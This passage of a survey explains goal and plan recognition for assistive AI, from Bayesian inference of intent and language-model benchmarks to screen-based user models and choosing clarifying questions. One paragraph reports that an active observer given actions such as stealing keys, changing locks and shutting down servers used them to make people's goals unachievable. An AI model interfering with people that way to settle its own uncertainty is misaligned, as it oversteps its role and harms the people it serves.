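A person who reaches or fetches in this way is easier to help even if the assistant assumes only that people act efficiently, because legible motion is designed for an observer who assumes this. The assistant could also assume that the person is trying to inform it. It would then treat fetching the kettle first as evidence that the person isn't making tea, since someone making tea who wanted to be understood would have fetched the tea first. This inference would be a mistake if the person had forgotten that the assistant was there.

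### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) measured how much harm this mistake and the opposite one do. In the paper's example, a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement watches a person to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a person who wants to teach the robot will always cross the grass.

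The robot sees the person take the pavement. With equal priors, a robot that expects ordinary behaviour gives the grass a probability of 1/3 of being allowed:

(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

Suppose a person walks on the pavement instead of the grass. A robot that expects the person to be teaching it gives a probability of 0 to the grass being usable, because a teacher would have used the grass if they could. If the person is teaching, this robot is right, and a robot that doesn't expect teaching has failed to use some of the information in the person's choice. If the person just happened to take the pavement, the first robot has become certain that the grass is unusable on weak evidence.

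Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is at least as costly as the first, in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. From best to worst, allowing for ties, the four combinations are:

1. The person teaches and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot expects ordinary behaviour.
3. The person behaves ordinarily and the robot expects this.
4. The person behaves ordinarily and the robot expects teaching.

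The proof takes three steps. When a person is teaching, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as one that doesn't, because it responds to the teacher in the best possible way. When the robot doesn't expect teaching, a person who teaches it gets a result at least as good as one who behaves ordinarily, because teaching is defined as behaviour that does no worse than ordinary behaviour with such a robot. When a person behaves ordinarily, a robot that expects this does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because it responds to ordinary behaviour in the best possible way. So a robot that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour does at least as well as one that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching.

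They then checked this ranking against data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, each either safe or carrying a 2-point penalty per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. One group earned money only for their own points. The other group knew that a learner would watch them and then play in a different grid, and they earned money for the learner's points as well. These teachers tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes looped repeatedly over the same safe tiles.

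Simulated robots then inferred the rules from each person's path. As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with ordinary players than the robot that expected ordinary behaviour did with teachers. Surprisingly, the robot that expected teaching also did slightly worse than the other robot when both learned from teachers, although that difference was not statistically significant.

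Part of the reason is that people who are trying to teach don't all do it in the way the model describes. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the teachers, and the ordinary model was better for the rest. When the researchers simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, which was still higher than the other robot's. The mixture therefore can't be the whole explanation, and people must also depart from the teaching model in ways that nobody has identified.

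A blend of the two models predicted the teachers' moves far better than either did alone, but it didn't help the robot infer the rules any more accurately. A model can predict most of what people do, such as filling the kettle, and still be wrong about the few actions that distinguish one goal from another.

These findings are compatible with those for CLIPS, which did much better than a literal listener. That listener ignored the person's goal altogether, whereas Milli and Dragan's more cautious robot still infers a goal from behaviour, just without assuming that the person is teaching. CLIPS is similarly cautious. It treats the person's movements as ordinary efficient behaviour and assumes that the speaker picks which important actions to mention at random. If someone asks for one key, CLIPS doesn't infer from this that they don't need a second. A listener that made this inference would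 have brought only one key to the player who needed two.

The experiment covered demonstrations on a grid, so it doesn't show how much an assistant should infer from speech. A sentence addressed to the assistant is clearly meant for it, but someone walking across the kitchen is seldom trying to tell it anything. Gestures are harder to classify, because someone who stretches towards a high shelf may be showing the assistant which bowl to fetch or may just be trying to reach the bowl.

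## Learned models and language models as recognisers

Nearly every observer described so far depends on knowledge that someone wrote down, such as a plan library or a model of the actions. A learned recogniser gets this knowledge from examples. For instance, it needs enough records of people using a microwave instead of a written description of what a microwave does.

A recogniser trained on examples can also learn a person's habits without learning to use what they are doing now. Suppose a resident makes tea on 95 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other five. One morning they open the cupboard that holds the coffee. With the likelihoods used earlier (0.12 for someone who wants tea, 0.88 for someone who wants coffee), the probability of tea should fall from 0.95 to 0.72, and it should fall much further when they take the coffee out. A recogniser that has only learned that this person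 drinks tea will stay at 0.95. It will still be right on 95% of mornings, so the problem won't show up in its overall accuracy. A better test is to show the recogniser more and more of each plan and check whether its answers improve.

### Recognition without a hand-written model

*A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues) reviews methods that start without a model of the environment. "Model-agnostic" methods map observations directly to a goal, usually with a neural network that classifies action sequences. "Model-approximate" methods learn a rough model of the actions from data, then use it to recognise goals much as a planner-based observer would.

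Goal Recognition as Q-Learning, or GRAQL, is a model-agnostic method from 2022. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to a reward. In the kitchen with two cupboards, it could work like this:

1. For each goal, a simulated cook practises in a simulator and earns a reward of 1 on reaching the goal.
2. After each action, the program updates its estimate of how valuable that action was. A reward loses 10% of its value for every further step needed to reach it, and α sets how fast the program learns:

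new value = old value + α × (reward + 0.9 × best value available next − old value)

3. With enough practice, the program has a table of values for each goal. Opening the left cupboard is worth 0.81 to someone making tea, who then needs two more actions. It is worth 0.73 to someone making coffee or pasta, who needs three more.
4. When a real person acts, the observer looks up their actions in every table and picks the goal whose table fits best. A simple measure of fit is the sum of the values.

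If the person opens the left cupboard and takes out the tea, the sum is 1.71 for tea and 1.46 for coffee. The observer runs no planner at this point, so recognition is fast.

The recogniser needs long training before use, and Amado and colleagues warn that this makes it hard to adapt when the goals change often. The simulator supplies unlimited practice, but someone has to build it, and a kitchen simulator has to include what a microwave does. The simulated cook also learns the most efficient way to make tea, so the observer still assumes that people are efficient, although nobody stated that assumption.

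Methods that learn from recordings don't need the simulator, but they do need a lot of data. In one comparison in the survey, deep learning could rival Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method, but only in a few domains and with a very large training set. In another, planning did better when a plan's steps could come in different orders, and learning did better when particular actions went with particular goals. Learning would therefore work better for a resident who always takes the same mug for coffee than for one who cooks dinner in a different order every night.

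### Four language models against landmark counting

A large language model has learned from a lot of text about kitchens, lorries and toy blocks, so it might recognise goals without any examples of the task. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Kin Max Gusmão and colleagues tested this in May 2026. They gave each model a formal description of the actions, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions in order. The model had to score every goal, return the goal or goals with the highest score, and then explain its answer.

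The researchers tested the models on four planning domains. Blocks World is the hardest to guess blindly because each problem has about 20 candidate goals. Driverlog, which involves drivers, trucks and packages, has about seven, and Campus has two. Dock-Worker Robots also has about seven, and its full plans average 52 actions. The researchers showed the models 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the actions and compared them with landmark counting. They used 429 problems at each partial level and 163 at 100%.

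The table gives results across all four domains. As in the earlier tests, a hit means that the true goal was among those returned. Precision is the chance that a goal picked at random from those returned is the true one.

| Observer | Hit rate, 10% seen | Goals returned, 10% seen | Precision, 10% seen | Hit rate, all seen | Precision, all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 1.3 | 39.4% | 98.8% | 89.1% |
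| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 4.9 | 27.6% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 4.6 | 14.9% | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 4.1 | 16.4% | 44.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 0.1 | 3.0% | 24.5% | 23.9% |

An assistant that had to choose one goal after seeing 10% of the actions would do better with landmark counting than with GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. GPT-OSS-20B's hit rate makes it seem far better, but it returned almost five goals per problem. GPT-5.4's hit rate of 47.3% is even more misleading, because its precision was 14.9%, compared with about 10% for a random pick from the full list of candidates.

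The hit rate can fall while a model improves. When GPT-5.4 was given 30% of the actions instead of 10%, its hit rate dropped from 47.3% to 37.1%, but it returned 2.0 goals instead of 4.6, and its precision rose to 22.4%. A model can also get a hit by giving every goal the same score, because all the goals then tie for first place, which counts as a hit under this scoring rule. GPT-OSS did this in one problem after finding that the listed actions could not follow one another.

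GPT-4o behaves most like the recogniser that always answers "tea". Its hit rate was the same whether it saw all the actions or a tenth of them, and its precision rose only because it returned fewer goals. Its explanations often contradicted its scores. In one, it stated that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. It also tended to favour the first goal in the list.

The models in the table generated very different amounts of text, so the results don't establish that a small model is better at this task than a large one. GPT-OSS generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, and GPT-5.4 only about 1,200. GPT-5.4 probably reasoned much less before answering, so the results don't show how well it could do with more reasoning. Generating more text isn't enough by itself, since Qwen generated the most and often returned an empty answer. The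 prompt also asked for the scores before the explanation and didn't mention that some actions might be missing. Gusmão and colleagues put the scores first to keep a model from arguing its way to a score, and they leave open whether reasoning first would help.

Stronger models have appeared since then, so these figures should be read as results for particular models and one prompt. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) presents a test that is harder because it has no list of candidate goals. A simulated user has false beliefs about the starting state and tells a robot only some of their goals. The language model receives the plan the user expects, the stated goals, and both the real starting state and the one the user believes, and has to name every goal, including the unstated ones.

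The test consists of 500 generated problems in five domains. Among the models with fairly complete results, Qwen3.5-27B did best, naming 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the domain. It named every goal and nothing extra in only 12% to 52% of problems. This is hard partly because a plan brings about more than its goals. Someone who makes tea also ends up with an open cupboard and a warm kettle, and the plan alone doesn't show which of these they wanted. None of the models asked the user which they wanted unless prompted to. All the models were open-weight and had at most 70 billion parameters, so this test doesn't measure the strongest models either.

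### A language model proposes and Bayes' rule weighs

GPT-4o could list plausible goals, but it did not accumulate evidence for them. In a hybrid system, a language model proposes hypotheses and estimates how well each one explains an action, and Bayes' rule combines the estimates. CLIPS, the assistant that combines words and actions, works partly this way, but its designers had to write the action model and the list of goals.

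*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates those parts too. The system answers questions about what people in a story or video believe or want. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind (ToM).

In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees some fresh roses. A monkey gets into the shop and nibbles them without her knowledge, and she then starts arranging them in a bouquet for a customer. The question is whether she believes the roses are fresh. AutoToM starts with the simplest model that could answer this, which includes what Kavya has seen and what she believes. The language model suggests a few possibilities for each and estimates the probabilities that link them. At this stage, the two answers are equally likely.

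AutoToM then decides whether its model is good enough by calculating a utility:

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden mental states in the model)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. The second term discourages needless complexity. Here U is −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is below the required −0.693, so AutoToM expands the model to include Kavya's goal and action. She wants a beautiful bouquet and has started using these roses, which makes sense only if she thinks they are fresh. If adding mental states doesn't help enough, AutoToM adds earlier events.

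With three hidden states, an answer passes once its probability reaches about 67%. That threshold may be enough for a multiple-choice question, but it is low for an assistant about to act.

AutoToM, with GPT-4o as its language model, averaged 80.9% on five sets of theory-of-mind questions, while GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4%. The largest gain, from 44.0% to 75.5%, came on a set that combines video with very long descriptions. When the researchers chose the mental states by hand for each set, the average was 82.7%, so automating this choice lowered the average by less than two percentage points.

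These results support the division of labour, at least for a model that weighs evidence badly, but they don't show how much a newer model would gain from it. AutoToM also inherits some of the language model's weaknesses. It sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses, and its probability estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't correct these errors.

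In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes short programs that might describe a person's habits, and Bayesian inference weighs them against what the person does. A program can represent a routine such as filling the kettle on entering the kitchen. That routine is hard to explain with a planner on a morning when the person drinks juice and doesn't need hot water.

A model that can correctly answer questions about someone's beliefs may still fail to act usefully towards them. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on 200 trials each of a coordination task. Instructing the models to reason about other participants' beliefs to a particular depth did not reliably change what they did. Most failed to send coherent nonverbal signals, and even when the signals were coherent, the models receiving them failed to act on them.

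### Learning about a person from their screen

A test question supplies the relevant facts, but an assistant on someone's computer has to find them among hundreds of emails and screenshots. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for this. Its general user model, or GUM, is a growing list of plain-language statements about a person, each with a confidence rating. After a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the list may include "User is invited to friend's wedding" at 1.0 and a statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit at 0.4.

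The system builds the list in five steps:

1. **Observe.** A vision-language model turns screenshots into a written account of what the user sees and does.
2. **Audit.** A language model blocks material the user would probably not want it to keep, such as a bank password.
3. **Propose.** The language model explains what the activity suggests, writes statements about the user, and rates its confidence in each from 1 to 10.
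4. **Retrieve.** A search finds earlier statements on the same subject.
5. **Revise.** The language model rewrites the old and new statements together and rates them again.

In the paper's example, the list includes a statement that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6. After the user sends recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the revised statement is that the user is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes, with a confidence of 10. The language model writes these ratings itself and, unlike AutoToM, doesn't calculate them from the probability of the evidence under competing explanations.

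Eighteen people tested the system on their last 200 emails. They judged 76% of the sampled statements correct, including all of those with a confidence of 10. The researchers assessed the confidence ratings overall with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and rating everything at 0.5 scores 0.25. The full system scored 0.17, and a version without the retrieval step scored 0.36.

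Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues describe the ratings as well calibrated, but the score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 that a system would have scored by giving every statement the same confidence of 0.76. The main fault was that the ratings were too low, which is safer for an assistant than overconfidence. There were exceptions, such as a false interest that came from a phishing email and appeared in one participant's list with fairly high confidence.

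Five people then used Gumbo, an assistant that makes suggestions from a GUM, for five days. On the first day it only observed. Participants judged 79% of its statements about them correct, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than if it had given every statement a probability of 0.5. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. For one person about to move, Gumbo worked backwards from the move-in date to produce a schedule that took account of the budget and the roommate, and suggested moving services. Another 21% of suggestions were reasonable but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out, and some were for things the person had already done. Two of the five wanted to keep using it. All five knew the researchers or someone the researchers knew, so strangers might be less forgiving.

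*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) presents LongNAP, a system that uses a person's last 16 actions to predict their next eight, or about two minutes of activity. The study used four weeks of phone screenshots from 20 people. A vision-language model labelled about 360,000 actions, each lasting around 15 seconds.

LongNAP first writes a guess about what the person is doing. It uses the guess to search a memory of its earlier reasoning about that person, revises the guess using what it finds, and then predicts what the person will do next. During training, another language model compares the prediction with what the person did and gives a reward between 0 and 1 based on their similarity. No human has to label the goals, because the prediction is scored against the person's later actions.

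The researchers trained a separate LongNAP model for each person on the first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth. The average similarity was 0.38. The best alternative, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash given examples of the person's past behaviour, scored 0.27. The same language model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so LongNAP might have learned to write predictions that this model rates highly, whether or not they are more accurate. However, two of the researchers also compared predictions themselves and preferred LongNAP's in 79% of cases.

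About 17% of the predictions scored at least 0.5, which roughly means that the actions were right but some details or the order were wrong. Among the most confident tenth of predictions, 26% did. An assistant that relied on each confident prediction in full would be wrong about three times out of four. It might do better if it needed only one of the eight actions to be right.

Even a perfect prediction of what a person will do wouldn't reveal their goal. In one of the paper's examples, a user snoozes an alarm three times and the system predicts a fourth. The prediction is probably right, but the person may still want to get up.

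### Goals that nobody listed

Most of the methods in earlier sections choose from a fixed list of goals, but a language model can generate its own list and revise it as evidence arrives.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a cooking assistant that uses a language model to infer what a person wants to make. After each action or remark, the model adds goals that now seem plausible, drops those that have lost support, and scores the rest. In their example, a person asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts water on to boil. The model rates pasta as more likely than rice, so the robot fetches pasta. When the person adds it to the pot, several pasta dishes are still possible, so the robot asks whether the sauce should be red or white.

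The researchers tested the system, BALI, with a list of 30 known goals and without one, mostly in simulation. It made fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions, and fewer than an earlier system that inferred open-ended goals from conversation. However, the language model both proposes the goals and scores them, so if it doesn't propose rice pudding, its scores for the other dishes don't show that a dish is missing.

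Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, argue that better prediction can't help an assistant recognise needs it has no way to represent. An assistant that anticipates needs extrapolates from past evidence and chooses among those it can already represent. Its uncertainty covers only those options, so it can be confident, and even well calibrated, when its description of the task leaves out what matters. They conclude that anticipation improves the timing of help inside "a closed world of representable goals" but doesn't add goals to it. They are most concerned with "unknown unknowns", gaps that neither the user nor the system has noticed. They report no experiment, but sort existing systems into six groups and judge that none fully handles such gaps.

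The argument is correct for a fixed list, such as the one that had tea on it but not sugar. It needs a change for a language model, because almost any household need can be put into words. Sikes and Sreedharan's models could express every hidden goal but still missed many of them. Their difficulty was finding the right goals, and better models or more evidence could help with that.

An observer can also allow for goals that are not on its list. Suppose the kitchen observer reserves a prior of 0.1 for "something else" and divides the remaining 0.9 among tea, coffee and pasta in the usual proportions. Suppose also that a person with an unlisted goal is equally likely to open either cupboard. After the left cupboard opens, the probability is 0.73 for tea and 0.12 for something else. The person then takes out the sugar and leaves the tea. If this has a probability of 0.05 under each listed goal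 and 0.3 under an unlisted one, tea falls to 0.46 and "something else" rises to 0.44. The observer still doesn't know what the person wants, but it now has good reason to ask. The 0.3 is the least reliable part of this calculation, because nobody can say with much confidence how people behave when they pursue a goal that nobody has described.

This remedy doesn't help with needs the person hasn't noticed. A guest who doesn't know the milk has gone off will make tea as usual, so "something else" will stay improbable. An assistant could look for obstacles in the guest's plan, as Allen and Perrault's railway clerk does, but it would need information that the guest takes milk in tea and that this carton is out of date. A language model is useful here because it can supply many requirements, such as milk for tea, without anyone listing them for it.

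Gumbo is a partial counterexample to the argument. After one participant had been reading about a new theoretical framework, Gumbo wrote, unprompted, an outline of a paper that used it. The participant usually began work on a new idea with such an outline, and Gumbo had learned this habit. The suggestion was new to the participant at that moment, but it was still an extrapolation from past behaviour, as Kaur and colleagues would expect. They are right that an assistant can't anticipate a need without information that points to it. The same is true of a human helper, so this limit is a reason to give the assistant more ways to find out what the person needs, not an objection to anticipation itself.

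## Watching, moving and asking to find out a goal

Most of the methods so far are passive. An active observer also has to decide where to look, when to move and what to ask.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice with a single monitor. Someone is about to walk across a grid to either a green goal or a purple one. The observer knows where they will start and can put a monitor on one square, which triggers if the walker steps there. One square lies on the best route to both goals, so a monitor there would almost certainly trigger but would tell the observer nothing about the goal. Another square lies only on the way to the green goal. If a monitor there triggers, the goal is probably green, and if it doesn't, purple becomes more likely. The second square is the better choice, even though the monitor may never trigger.

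### Fitting observation around other work

A household robot usually has jobs besides watching people. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) imagine a robot that has to clean the bathroom, fetch food from the kitchen, and open the right door when a person wants to leave. Watching the person takes time away from cleaning, so they treat the two jobs as one POMDP, in which the hidden part is the person's position and goal.

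Their simplest test is a corridor with 21 doors that only the observer can open. A simulated person walks to one of them and waits. At each step the observer can work (10 points), do nothing (0), look at the person (−2) or open a door. Opening a door earns 100 points if the person is waiting there and loses 100 if not. Looking therefore leaves the observer 12 points worse off than working for that step.

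Under the best policy, the observer works for several steps before looking once. An earlier look is rarely worthwhile, because someone heading for the far end passes many other doors first. If the person is waiting, the observer opens the door. If not, it goes back to work and looks again a few steps later.

In a second test, the person visits four places in a room and needs help at the last one. The observer works behind a wall and has to walk to where it can see the person. The table shows average scores over 1,000 simulated runs.

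| Observer | Corridor | Room |
|---|---|---|
| Always sees the person, at no cost | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Balances work and watching | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Only works | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Only tries to recognize the goal | 68.1 | 53.3 |

Without a constant view, the observer scores 8% lower in the corridor and 2% lower in the room, so a few well-timed looks are nearly as good as continuous watching. But this person is very easy to predict. They walk straight to the goal and wait there indefinitely, so the observer can work out when a look will be useful. The method also scales badly, as the solver failed on versions with more than about 6,000 states, roughly the size of this one small room.

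### Checking the places that rule goals out

Shvo and McIlraith (2020), in a paper also titled *Active Goal Recognition*, use landmarks to decide where to look. A landmark is a fact that every plan for a goal must include. In their example, a suspect is trying to leave a city by plane, train or bus, and the police have one drone. Every route to the airport passes the library, and no efficient route to the train or bus station does. The program picks landmarks that, like this one, belong to as few goals as possible, and plans how to get a sensor there. If the drone sees the suspect at the library, the program rules out the train and the bus.

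An observer that can act can also become certain about a goal by interfering. Shvo and McIlraith point out that the police could settle the question by flying the suspect to the airport themselves. When they gave their program actions such as changing locks, stealing keys and shutting down servers, it used them to make goals unachievable, since that eliminates a goal more reliably than looking does. A kitchen robot could similarly rule out tea-making by hiding the tea. The researchers prevent this by removing every observer action that affects a landmark of any goal.

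They tested the method on 15 problems in each of seven domains. Their measure, convergence, is the share of the actor's actions still to come when the observer settles on the right goal, so higher is better. Active observers beat passive ones in every domain, by 5.5 percentage points (in the drone example) to 21.8 points (with dock-worker robots). In a grid of locked doors, after a fifth of the actor's actions, the passive observer had yet to rule out 80% of the wrong goals, compared with 10% for the active one.

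These figures are probably too favourable. All the simulated actors followed optimal plans, so the program would have inferred the wrong goal for a suspect who took a detour past the library on the way to the train. The tests also treated the observer's actions as instantaneous, as if the drone arrived the moment the program sent it.

### Keeping track of someone out of sight

Eliminating goals outright is risky when people take detours. Zhang and colleagues use probabilities instead, and track the person's position and goal together. After each time step, the observer updates this joint belief in two stages. It first predicts where the person will have gone under each goal:

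predicted(new position, goal) = sum over old positions of P(new position | old position, goal) × belief(old position, goal)

It then corrects the prediction using what it saw, or didn't see, from where it stood:

belief(new position, goal) is proportional to P(observation | new position, observer's position) × predicted(new position, goal)

For example, a person in the hall is equally likely to want the kitchen or the bedroom. They reach the room they want within one time step with probability 0.8 and otherwise stay in the hall. A robot looks into the kitchen and sees nobody.

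| Where the person is | What they want | Predicted | After seeing an empty kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Kitchen | 0.40 | 0 |
| Hall | Kitchen | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Hall | Bedroom | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Bedroom | Bedroom | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The probability that the person wants the bedroom is now 0.83, although the robot hasn't seen them since they were in the hall. A recognizer that uses only sightings would still give a probability of 0.5.

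The observer also needs a way to compare the places it could look. Ideally it would choose the one that most increases its belief in the true goal, but it doesn't know which goal is true. Zhang and colleagues therefore average over the goals, weighting each by its current probability, which gives the sum of the squared beliefs:

reward = sum over goals of belief(goal)²

The reward is 0.5 when two goals are equally likely and 1 when one goal is certain. If the robot looks into the kitchen, it has a 0.4 probability of finding the person there, which gives a reward of 1. Otherwise the reward is 0.17² + 0.83², or about 0.72, so the average reward for looking there is 0.83. If the robot looks into the hall instead, the average stays at 0.5, because the person is equally likely to be there under either goal.

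A single look is easy to evaluate this way, but a robot that has to walk somewhere first must compare whole sequences of moves. There are too many to check, so the robot samples them with Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, it tries a series of moves, draws a possible goal and position for the person from its current belief, works out what it would see, and updates the belief. Moves that have led to high rewards get more of the later simulations. After 100 simulations, the robot makes the move with the best estimated value and starts again.

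### When the simpler observer won

The researchers tested four observers on grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 squares. Each observer can see five squares ahead and two to each side unless an obstacle blocks the view. The simulated actor has one of three possible goals. It takes the easiest path according to a map of difficulty that the observers can't see, so its route often looks inefficient to them.

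The first observer moves at random, and the second searches for the actor and then follows it. Both use a passive, cost-based recognizer that learns only from sightings of the actor. The third and fourth observers keep a joint belief. The third is greedy and always heads for the actor's most likely position, while the fourth uses the tree search.

The table gives results for the easiest setting, where the actor starts three squares away on the small grid, and the hardest, where it starts ten squares away on the large one. An observer succeeds if it gives the true goal a probability above 0.5 at the end of the episode. Convergence is the share of the episode that remains once this probability has reached 0.5 and no longer drops below it.

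| Observer | Easiest: success | Easiest: convergence | Hardest: success | Hardest: convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 24% | 0.12 | 12% | 0.06 |
| Search and follow | 66% | 0.26 | 16% | 0.08 |
| Greedy, joint belief | 82% | 0.35 | 60% | 0.22 |
| Tree search, joint belief | 82% | 0.39 | 30% | 0.12 |

The greedy observer had better convergence than the tree search in four of the six settings, and did worse only in the two where the actor started close by. Some of the gaps are tiny, but in the hardest setting the greedy observer succeeded in 30 of the 50 tasks and the search in 15. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the search didn't look far enough ahead. On the large grids it looked only four steps ahead on average, and most of the reward comes from seeing the actor. An observer that can't foresee a sighting has little reason to prefer any direction, whereas the greedy observer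 keeps walking towards the most likely spot.

The greedy rule works on these grids because almost the only difficulty is seeing the actor. In a home, standing next to someone may reveal less about their goal than looking at the ingredients on the counter.

The joint belief made a clearer difference. When the researchers ran both kinds of inference on the same observations, the joint belief outperformed the passive recognizer in every setting, regardless of which observer had collected the data. Much of the benefit of active recognition in these tests therefore came from learning from empty squares, which a fixed camera could also do.

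In the 2026 follow-up that tried a vision-language model as the model of the actor, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the observer's rule for moving. They used reinforcement learning to train an observer to choose its moves from an image of the joint belief, rewarding it for keeping the actor in view and becoming more certain of the goal. It converged sooner than the hand-written observer in six of nine settings, tied in one and did worse in two. On the largest grid, with the actor starting seven squares away, it scored 23%, compared with 19% for the hand-written observer. Training may work better than a short search for choosing where to look, at least on grids like the ones used for training.

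### Choosing a question

Asking is often quicker than following someone around, but it interrupts them. An observer that can ask only a few questions should choose the ones from which it expects to learn most. The usual measure is expected information gain:

gain(question) = H(now) − sum over answers of P(answer) × H(after that answer)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that AutoToM uses, but in bits, so it is 1 when two goals are equally likely.

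In the kitchen, with probabilities of 0.4 for tea, 0.4 for coffee and 0.2 for pasta, the entropy is 1.52 bits. If the assistant asks "Tea?", a yes reduces it to 0, while a no leaves coffee at two thirds and pasta at one third, for an entropy of 0.92 bits. The expected entropy after the answer is 0.6 × 0.92, or 0.55 bits, so the gain is 0.97 bits. "Pasta?" gains only 0.72 bits, because the answer is probably no, and a no leaves tea and coffee equally likely.

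In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) prove that if all the possibilities are equally likely and the answers are truthful, the best yes-or-no question splits the possibilities in half. A question with more possible answers can remove more uncertainty. For example, "Tea, coffee or pasta?" would remove all 1.52 bits. But a menu of 50 dishes would be tiresome, so they recommend questions with a few, evenly balanced answers.

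In *Sequential Plan Recognition*, Mirsky, Stern and colleagues (2017) used questions to cut down the huge number of explanations that a plan library can produce. Their example is software in which students do simulated chemistry experiments. A student trying to find out which of four substances react might test them in pairs or mix all four together. If the student mixes two of them, both strategies are still possible. After seven actions, the library-based program PHATT had 11,759 explanations on average.

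The observer asks whether a particular plan is part of what the student is doing. If the answer is no, the observer drops every explanation that contains the plan or a more detailed version of it. If the answer is yes, the observer keeps every explanation compatible with the plan, including unfinished ones that don't contain it yet but could still develop into it. The researchers prove that this procedure never discards an explanation that could turn out to be right.

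They tested it on 35 records of students' work, in which experts had marked the correct explanation. After seven actions, choosing questions by information gain took 18.3 questions on average to narrow the explanations down as far as possible. Asking about the most probable plan took 18.9, and asking about plans at random took 27.8.

Few people would answer 18 questions about seven actions. Better questions wouldn't help much, since telling apart 11,759 equally likely explanations takes 13 or 14 yes-or-no questions even if each one halves the list. A helper can ask far fewer questions if it sticks to differences that affect what it should do.

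### When an answer would change the decision

Information gain doesn't measure whether an answer will affect what the observer does. Suppose the assistant can only fill the kettle, which would be useful for tea, coffee and pasta. Asking "Tea?" still gains 0.97 bits, but the assistant will fill the kettle whatever the answer, so it has no reason to ask.

The value of information, a standard idea in decision theory, measures how much an answer can be expected to improve the decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents:

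net value(question) = sum over answers of P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now) − cost of asking

V is the expected payoff of the best action given what the agent believes. Suppose the assistant can fetch one ingredient, and the right one is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Its best guess now has an expected payoff of 0.4. If it first asks "Tea?", it will always be right after a yes and right two thirds of the time after a no, which raises the expected payoff to 0.8. The answer is worth the difference, 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.2 for "Pasta?". If the annoyance of being asked lowers the payoff by 0.3, the assistant should ask the first question but not the second.

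In Dong and colleagues' system, the language model estimates the user's likely goals, proposes questions and predicts the answers. The system asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive net value. Dong and colleagues tested it on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping against several alternatives, including agents that ask until their confidence passes a threshold. Without any tuning, it did at least as well as the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A fixed threshold can't account for the stakes, since 80% confidence may be enough to guess an animal but not to diagnose a disease.

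The rule evaluates one question at a time, so the agent can stop asking too soon. If two answers together would change the decision but neither would alone, each question has a value of zero and the agent acts without asking either.

### Whether language models ask about what matters

A language model can ask a fluent question without first identifying what information is missing. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that, without an explicit signal for reducing uncertainty, models tend to ask generic, safe questions that yield little information.

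Kobalczyk and colleagues have the model list 20 solutions that fit the information so far and write five possible questions. The model then answers each question for every solution, and the user gets the question that splits the list most evenly. In an animal-guessing game, this raised GPT-3.5's score after ten questions from 4.9 to 6.2, on a scale where 10 means that the right animal is its top guess. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 5.5 to 6.8, but it reached 6.6 simply by choosing among its own five questions. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities did worse than treating them all as equally likely, so the model's estimates of which animals people choose were misleading.

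They also tested the method on programming tasks with vague instructions. They conclude that stronger models gain less from it, but for the two GPT models this held on only one of the two sets of tasks. With yes-or-no questions on the easier set, the method added 15 percentage points to GPT-3.5's accuracy and 2 to GPT-4o-mini's. On the harder set, it added 9 points for GPT-3.5 and 12 for GPT-4o-mini. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later* (2025) found that a similar sampling method helped models play a version of Battleship with questions in ordinary language. The method raised the average information gained per question by up to 0.227 bits, to 94% of the theoretical maximum.

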